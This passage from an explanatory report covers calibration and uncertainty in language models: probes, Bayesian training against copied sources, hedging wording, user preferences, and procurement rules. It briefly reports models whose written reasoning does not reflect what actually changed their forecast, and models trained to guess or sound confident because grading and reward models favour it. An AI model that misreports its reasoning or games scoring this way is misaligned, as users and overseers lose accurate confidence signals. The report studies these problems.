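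Sarfati and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the forecaster's internal state whether its answer would be right. The probe's probabilities had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the forecaster's stated confidence. But the two separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe may therefore mainly have rescaled the forecaster's confidence, and replacing every stated 93% with 70% might do much the same.

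The results for GLM-4.5-Air, which hadn't trained on these questions, are better evidence that stated confidence omits some of the information available to the probe. The probe's AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for stated confidence, and its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26. The probe still had the higher AUROC when the researchers excluded responses whose reasoning mentioned a probability. With the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, using the probe instead of stated confidence reduced ECE from 0.29 to 0.05, but after similar exclusions the difference in AUROC could have been due to chance.

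Rescaling a model's stated confidence can give slightly better calibration than using a probe. Sarfati and colleagues compared the two on maths problems, using a model they had already trained to state calibrated confidence. The rescaled confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe, although the probe was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

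The written reasoning also sometimes failed to reflect what changed the forecast. The researchers removed one real article at a time from the forecaster's prompt, and in 460 cases this changed the stated probability by more than 5 points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. The probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of these 107 cases. This is a concern for methods like NOVA that train a model to write down its judgement of each passage, because those written judgements may not determine its confidence.

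A developer could use a probe's output as a target when training a model to state its confidence. This would make the stated confidence better reflect the information the model already has, but it wouldn't help if the model hadn't detected that a source was unreliable.

### Computed answers as targets

An outcome shows only whether an answer was right. With invented problems like those of Shao and colleagues, a developer can instead train the model towards the exact probability. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with reports that may be copies of one another. It cites *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (Linlu Qiu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) as evidence that Bayesian teaching can improve models' probabilistic reasoning.

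In one of Huang and colleagues' problems, a valve is open with a prior probability of 65%. Ava, who has been right in 8 of 10 earlier measurements, checks it and reports that it is open. Adding one success and one failure to her record gives a reliability of 9/12, or 75%, so the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.75}{0.65 \times 0.75 + 0.35 \times 0.25} = 0.85$$

Cleo then repeats Ava's report without checking the valve, so the probability should stay at 85%. If Ben had checked the valve himself and agreed, it would rise to 94%, because his record of 5 right and 1 wrong also implies a reliability of 75%.

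The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini in two ways. One version learned only from correct probabilities for sets of independent reports. The other also learned from matched sets of reports, with penalties for breaking three requirements:

1. Adding a copy should leave the probability unchanged.
2. A new measurement should have its correct effect, however many copies came before it.
3. The order of the reports should make no difference.

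After eight rounds of copying, the model trained only on correct probabilities had changed its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by an average of 1.0 for Qwen and 1.1 for Phi. A change of 1.0 would take a probability from 50% to 73% without any new evidence. With the extra training, the changes were about 0.1.

The models learned to discount copies rather than ignore all new reports. In one test, the same person reported the same result, and the prompt described it as either a copy or a new measurement. Qwen's response to this difference rose from 3% of the correct size to 78%, while its error on new measurements stayed about the same. The simpler training had used exact Bayesian answers, but none of its examples contained a copy, so the model never learned to treat copies differently. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the extra examples and the penalties.

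The method worked worst with unfamiliar numbers. When the priors and track records differed from those in training, Qwen's error in updating on new evidence fell only from 0.98 to 0.87 in log-odds, and its probabilities were slightly further from the correct ones than with the simpler training. Every source in training had been right more often than wrong. The new cases included sources with records such as 0 right and 3 wrong, whose reports should lower the probability of what they claim.

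Computed answers can be wrong if the assumptions about sources are wrong. Huang and colleagues note that labelling a copy as a new measurement would count the same evidence twice, and labelling a new measurement as a copy would lose evidence, but they didn't measure how much such mistakes would harm their models. In the valve example, the first mistake gives 94% instead of 85%, and the second gives 85% instead of 94%.

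Hidden connections between sources would do similar harm. Suppose Ava and Ben use the same gauge, so they always get the same reading. Their two reports then count as only one, and the correct probability that the valve is open is 85%. A researcher who assumed the reports were independent would train the model towards 94%. The model could match every target and still be overconfident. More training on the same targets wouldn't reveal the problem, but checking the valves would, because only 85% of them would be open.

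Outcomes are a noisier signal, however, because a single result is only weak evidence of whether 85% or 94% was the better forecast. It therefore seems sensible to use computed answers to teach structural rules, such as giving no weight to copies, and real outcomes to correct the assumed reliability of different kinds of source.

### Training compared with prompting

A prompt needs no training data, but one that asks for more reasoning makes every answer longer. Damani and colleagues trained one model with a reward only for right answers. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34 but lengthened its average response from 92 to 224 tokens. Their model trained with the Brier penalty reached an ECE of 0.09 using 113 tokens without the analysis, and 0.03 using 249 tokens with it. Training needs a lot of data up front, such as NOVA's 96,000 responses per model, and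 access to the model's weights. NOVA also still uses its prompt with the rules when it answers.

A prompt works only while it is in place, and earlier experiments showed that its effect can depend heavily on its wording. Training changes the model itself, but later training could undo the change. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only right answers raised expected calibration error (ECE) on other question sets from 0.40 to 0.46. Preference training that rewards confident wording could have a similar effect, so developers should measure calibration again after every later stage of training.

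Training helps most on problems similar to those used in training, as the results with the Brier penalty showed. CalibraRL also transferred unevenly. After training on TriviaQA, Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones on Natural Questions, but slightly more wrong than right on HotpotQA. A prompt can state a general principle that covers new cases, but a model may not apply the principle even if it understands it.

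If a developer can change the model's weights, training seems the better way to handle common defects in sources, such as copied reports and old pages. A prompt is more useful for facts about a particular collection, such as which of its publishers are campaign groups.

### Doubt whenever sources differ

The main danger is that a model will become less confident whenever its sources disagree. Most of the models in these experiments started out overconfident, so almost any loss of confidence would improve their scores, even if they had learned nothing about sources.

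NOVA's rule about contradiction comes close to this. In the example of the trial and the supplement seller's blog, the probability that the supplement is useless should be 94.2%, but a model that ignored both documents because they conflict would return to 50%. NOVA's higher AUROC shows that its training did more than lower confidence everywhere, but it doesn't show that the models can tell a serious conflict from a trivial one. Scoring calibration separately for each type of source would help show whether they can.

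Developers can avoid rewarding blanket doubt by including conflicts that should barely affect confidence. They could use matched examples like those of Huang and colleagues. One pair could show the trial with and without the seller's blog, and the model would lose reward if its confidence fell by more than about one percentage point. Another could add an equally good trial that found the opposite, which should lower confidence from 94.7% to 65%. Both pairs contain a contradiction, so a model could do well on both only by judging the strength of the evidence on each side.

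## Users who want a decisive answer

Even when a model has good reasons to say "about 60%", users may prefer to read "yes". Developers can't ignore this preference, because users can switch to a chatbot that sounds surer. Users also have some good reasons for wanting a definite answer.

### The case for a firm answer

Every qualification takes time to read. Someone who asks ten routine questions a day doesn't want ten paragraphs about the limits of web pages. People also have to act despite uncertainty, as when a shop owner must decide whether to sign a contract. If a model only lists considerations, the owner has to weigh them, often knowing less about the subject than the model does.

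Readers also learn to ignore doubt when it is routine. A hedge is informative only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged wrong answers about 2.2 times as often as right ones. If a model that is wrong 20% of the time hedged in this way, its hedged answers would be wrong 36% of the time. If it hedged every answer, that figure would be only 20%, so readers would lose nothing by skipping the hedges, and they would then also skip the one that mentioned a campaign group's mailing list.

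These are good arguments against expressing doubt that is uninformative or makes no difference to the user, but they don't justify reporting 90% confidence when the evidence supports 70%.

### Firm advice from a doubtful forecast

Suppose the shop owner can sign a delivery contract that costs £1,000 and would save £5,000 if the council doubles the congestion charge next year. Let $p$ be the probability that it does. In thousands of pounds, signing costs 1 whatever happens, and not signing costs $5p$ on average. The owner should therefore sign if

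$$5p > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 20\%$$

The advice is still to sign if doubts about a source lower the probability from 90% to 70%, but it changes to not signing if they lower it from 25% to 15%.

At 25%, the model can firmly recommend signing even though the charge probably won't double. It could say, "Sign the contract. There is only about a one in four chance that you'll need it, but it's cheap compared with the loss."

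The unsigned page about the council's plans, which raised the probability to 15%, was a case near the threshold. A model that mistook it for an article from an even-handed local paper would have estimated 31% and recommended that the owner sign.

For this owner, an estimate of 90% instead of 70% does no harm. But if the contract cost £4,000, the threshold would be 80%, and the same error would lead the owner to sign when it wasn't worthwhile. Models often don't know a user's costs, so a developer can't train a model to be accurate only around 20%.

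Doubt can also be a reason to check further. If the owner could find out for certain what the council will do, the contract would be necessary only with probability $p$, and the average cost would be $p$. Certainty is therefore worth

$$\min(1,\, 5p) - p$$

Most checks are less conclusive. Suppose the owner can instead read a second local paper that is right 80% of the time, independently of the evidence so far.

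| Probability of doubling | Best choice now | Value of certainty | Value of the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Sign | £100 | £0 |
| 70% | Sign | £300 | £0 |
| 25% | Sign | £750 | £400 |
| 15% | Don't sign | £600 | £310 |

If the probability starts at 15%, a positive result in the second paper would raise it to 41% and a negative one would lower it to 4%, so the paper could change the decision. If it starts at 70%, even a negative result would leave it at 37% and the owner would still sign, so there is no point in reading the paper.

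The difference between 90% and 70% does matter if the owner can ask the council directly and get a conclusive answer. If the call takes £200 worth of the owner's time, it is worthwhile at 70% but not at 90%. A model that can search for more evidence could make the same comparison, then search if the result might change its advice and otherwise answer firmly.

### What users say and do

Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 US chatbot users alongside their experiment on how models treat good and bad news outlets. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and matched the sample to the US population by age and sex. Before answering the survey, people read a short explanation of how a chatbot's first answer can conflict with a web page, and had to correctly answer two questions about it.

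Each participant then read three principles, each with an example. They rated their agreement with each principle from 1 to 9, and said how their trust in a chatbot and their use of it would change if they learned that it didn't follow the principle. The table shows the share who answered on the supportive side of the midpoint.

| Principle | Agree | Would trust the chatbot less | Would use it less |
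|---|---|---|---|
| Change an answer more for a more reliable source | 96% | 83% | 84% |
| Change it more when the source's figure is closer to the truth | 93% | 88% | 86% |
| Keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it | 84% | 74% | 76% |

The first row comes from only 144 people because the researchers reran the survey after finding inconsistent wording in that example. The earlier group of 155 gave similar answers. Age, education, income, gender and party together explained little of the variation. Users aged 55 and over said they would lose about one point more trust on the scale than users under 35 if a chatbot ignored reliability. Neither Democrats nor Republicans differed clearly from independents.

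The survey measured whether people endorse principles, which may not predict the answers they would choose. It is hard to disagree that a chatbot should trust reliable sources more, and participants could agree without having to accept a longer or less certain answer. They were also told that the reliability ratings weren't one-sided, which may have reassured people worried about political bias. Two of the principles assume that someone knows the true answer. If a model is 90% sure of an answer, it should ignore a contradicting page in the 90% of cases where the answer is right, but it has no way to identify those cases.

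In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's estimates of whether the models' answers were right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

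The wording of an expression of doubt can matter too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When it expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

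So users can benefit when a chatbot expresses doubt, at least if its answers are often wrong, but neither experiment shows that they would choose a chatbot that does so. A more direct test would give people real decisions with known consequences, vary only the wording of the answer, and record both their losses and which version they would use again.

### Rewards for confident wording

Training can turn a mild preference for confident answers into a habit. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A common formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

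$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Suppose people choose the more confident wording 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise the same. The reward model will learn to give confident wording an extra $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points. If the people comparing answers can't tell that a figure came from a campaign group's mailing list, a confident answer based on that figure will get the same bonus.

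Earlier work found evidence for each step:

- **Preferences.** Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that the people who compared answers for preference datasets were biased against expressions of uncertainty.
- **Reward models.** In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models favoured responses with high stated confidence, whatever the quality of the response.
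- **The trained model.** OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for the model's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions before this later training, and 0.074 after it.

These results are from older models, and developers have since changed their methods. But *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty* also found a bias against expressing doubt in the automated judges it tested, so replacing human judges with models doesn't necessarily remove it.

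Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests with right-or-wrong grading create a similar incentive, even if nobody prefers confident answers. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a model scores better on average by guessing, even when it has only a 5% chance of being right. Most of the influential tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers compete on these tests, so they have a reason to train models that guess.

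Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold $t$ in each question. A right answer would still score 1 and "I don't know" 0, but a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. With a threshold of 50%, it would expect to gain 0.2. Stating the threshold tells the model how costly an error is, much as the price of the contract does for the shop owner.

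This scoring only rewards a model for placing its confidence on the correct side of the threshold. With a 75% threshold, a model gains nothing by distinguishing an 80% chance from a 99% chance, but a user with a higher threshold may need that distinction. The Brier penalty that Damani and colleagues used in training rewards accuracy at every level of confidence.

### Four ways to word one answer

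Developers also have to decide how the model should express its doubt. Suppose the shop owner asks about the council's plans, and the model has found only the unsigned page. It could answer in any of these ways:

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Percentage | "There is about a 15% chance that the charge will double." |
| Range | "The chance is between 10% and 31%." |
| Reason for doubt | "About 15%. The only page reporting a plan is unsigned, and opponents of the charge may have written it." |
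| Condition | "Don't sign yet. The chance is about 15%, because the only page reporting a plan is unsigned. If a local paper confirms it independently, sign." |

The percentage is short, and the owner can compare it with the 20% threshold. But it doesn't show whether the estimate comes from years of council records or from one doubtful page. The range conveys more doubt but extends both above and below 20%.

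Naming the reason lets users apply what they know. If the owner recognises the page as the local paper's, signing becomes worthwhile. The last answer adds a recommendation and a check that could reverse it. It seems the most useful of the four for a decision this close, though it is the longest. The recommendation depends on the owner's costs. If the model doesn't have these, it could answer that the contract is worth signing only if the chance is above one in five, or request the contract's cost.

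A detailed explanation can still mislead users. Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length alone can raise trust. The stated reason may also not be the real one. In Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, removing an article sometimes changed a model's forecast without clearly changing its written reasoning. Developers should check that the model's probability changes when the problem named in the explanation is removed.

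A plain answer is enough when the stakes are low or when no plausible doubt would change the user's choice. If the owner's evidence supported a 90% probability, "Sign the contract, because the charge will very probably double" would be enough.

### Matching phrases to probabilities

Many users prefer words to percentages, but a model's "probably" may not correspond to any particular probability. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (RALC; Yeh, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method for choosing phrases according to how readers are likely to understand them. The method doesn't require retraining the model.

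1. **Build a phrase list.** The researchers collected hedging phrases from three large models. Another model inserted each phrase into statements that nobody could check, and three smaller models then rated how confident each statement sounded. The result for each phrase is a distribution of ratings, because readers interpret the same phrase differently.
2. **Estimate confidence in the answer.** In the version that worked best, the model answers each question 20 times, and its confidence is the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning.
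3. **Correct the estimate.** A formula with two adjustable numbers, fitted to questions with known answers, converts the confidence $\mu$ into a better-calibrated one, $\mu'$.
4. **Choose phrases.** The system finds the 30 phrases with the closest average ratings, then keeps the five whose whole distributions match best.
5. **Rewrite the answer.** A model edits the original answer using those phrases as a guide.

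The formula in step 3 is

$$\ln\frac{\mu'}{1-\mu'} = w \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b$$

Suppose 18 of the 20 answers agree, so $\mu$ is 0.90, and the fitted values are $w = 0.5$ and $b = -0.3$. The left side is then about 0.80, which gives a corrected confidence of 69%. The system would look for phrases that readers take to mean about 69%, even though 90% of the model's answers agreed.

Yeh and colleagues tested RALC with five open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension and short factual questions. They measured calibration using the confidence that the three smaller models, acting as readers, perceived in the rewritten text. With repeated sampling, expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 50%, 59% and 45% on the three sets. When they fitted the correction on one set and used it on another, ECE fell by 30% to 62%. RALC also did better than prompting the models to hedge,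 or giving the editing model the corrected confidence without the phrase list.

They also report reductions of up to 66% in a measure of their own, Faithfulness Divergence. It measures how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right, and gives more weight to impressions that readers share. But this measure can reward understatement. When readers agree closely on a perceived confidence $m$, it approaches

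$$\frac{1-m}{2m} \text{ for a right answer, and } \frac{m}{2(1-m)} \text{ for a wrong one}$$

For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, the measure's expected value is 0.50 if readers perceive that chance as 90% and 0.30 if they perceive it as 75%. Lower values are better, so the measure gives a better score when readers underestimate the chance, which means it isn't a proper scoring rule. The ECE results are better evidence that RALC works.

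The biggest gap is that no human readers judged the rewritten answers. The researchers checked their three model readers against an existing set of human ratings, but people who are in a hurry or used to a chatbot's hedges may read the phrases differently.

RALC also can't detect a source's bias if repeated sampling doesn't reveal it. If the campaigners' page leads the model to the same wrong answer every time, the correction lowers its confidence only as much as it would for any other unanimous answer. Fitting a separate correction for each type of source could help, if the system can recognise the types. Even then, the phrase would convey the amount of doubt but not the reason for it.

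### What governments and developers ask for

In July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025) ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first requires a model to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December 2025 memo from the director of the White House budget office, explains how to apply the order. New contracts must include terms on both principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the model's instructions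 for responding when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and for its test scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions.

The wording has since changed for many purchases. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, introduced a new contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026 (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It drops the ban on encoding partisan judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty remains. A day later, the Pentagon issued guidance that instead requires compliance with the original order and memo and gives purchasing staff template contract language (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

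In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate their own models and requires agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is true. That may be a problem for a rule requiring truthful answers, but it is less of a problem for a rule about uncertainty, because a model only has to estimate how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues' training greatly improved these estimates on familiar kinds of question.

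Others worry that the government could use the new clause politically. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" without making clear what that means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the clause much less harmful than earlier drafts, but says an administration could still interpret it broadly to pressure vendors.

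The word "reliable" matters in the rule. If thirty supplement sellers contradict a large trial, the reliable information isn't contradictory, so the model needn't present the question as open. But officials and vendors may disagree about which sources are reliable, especially on political subjects. The rule also sets no limit on hedging, so a vendor could claim compliance for a model that attached the same disclaimer to every answer, even though users would learn nothing from it. Agencies could address this by asking for separate calibration results for good and bad sources, and for tests that swap party labels.

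OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026. One of its five core values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Spec sets out aims, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

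An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a section headed "Express uncertainty", which Mowshowitz discussed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It was only a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec. It advised mentioning uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, which is essentially the shop owner's test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that guidelines in the new version are still weak defaults that a user can override by implication. Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's reliance on rules with the greater emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

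Under the new Spec, models should consider how users might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, but not make their decisions for them. This suggests that when a user demands a yes or no, the model can give the one-word answer first, then add a sentence if the doubt could change the user's choice. The model also has to make clear which question it is answering. If the charge has a 25% chance of doubling, the best one-word answer to "Will the charge double?" is no, and the best answer to "Should I sign the contract?" is yes.
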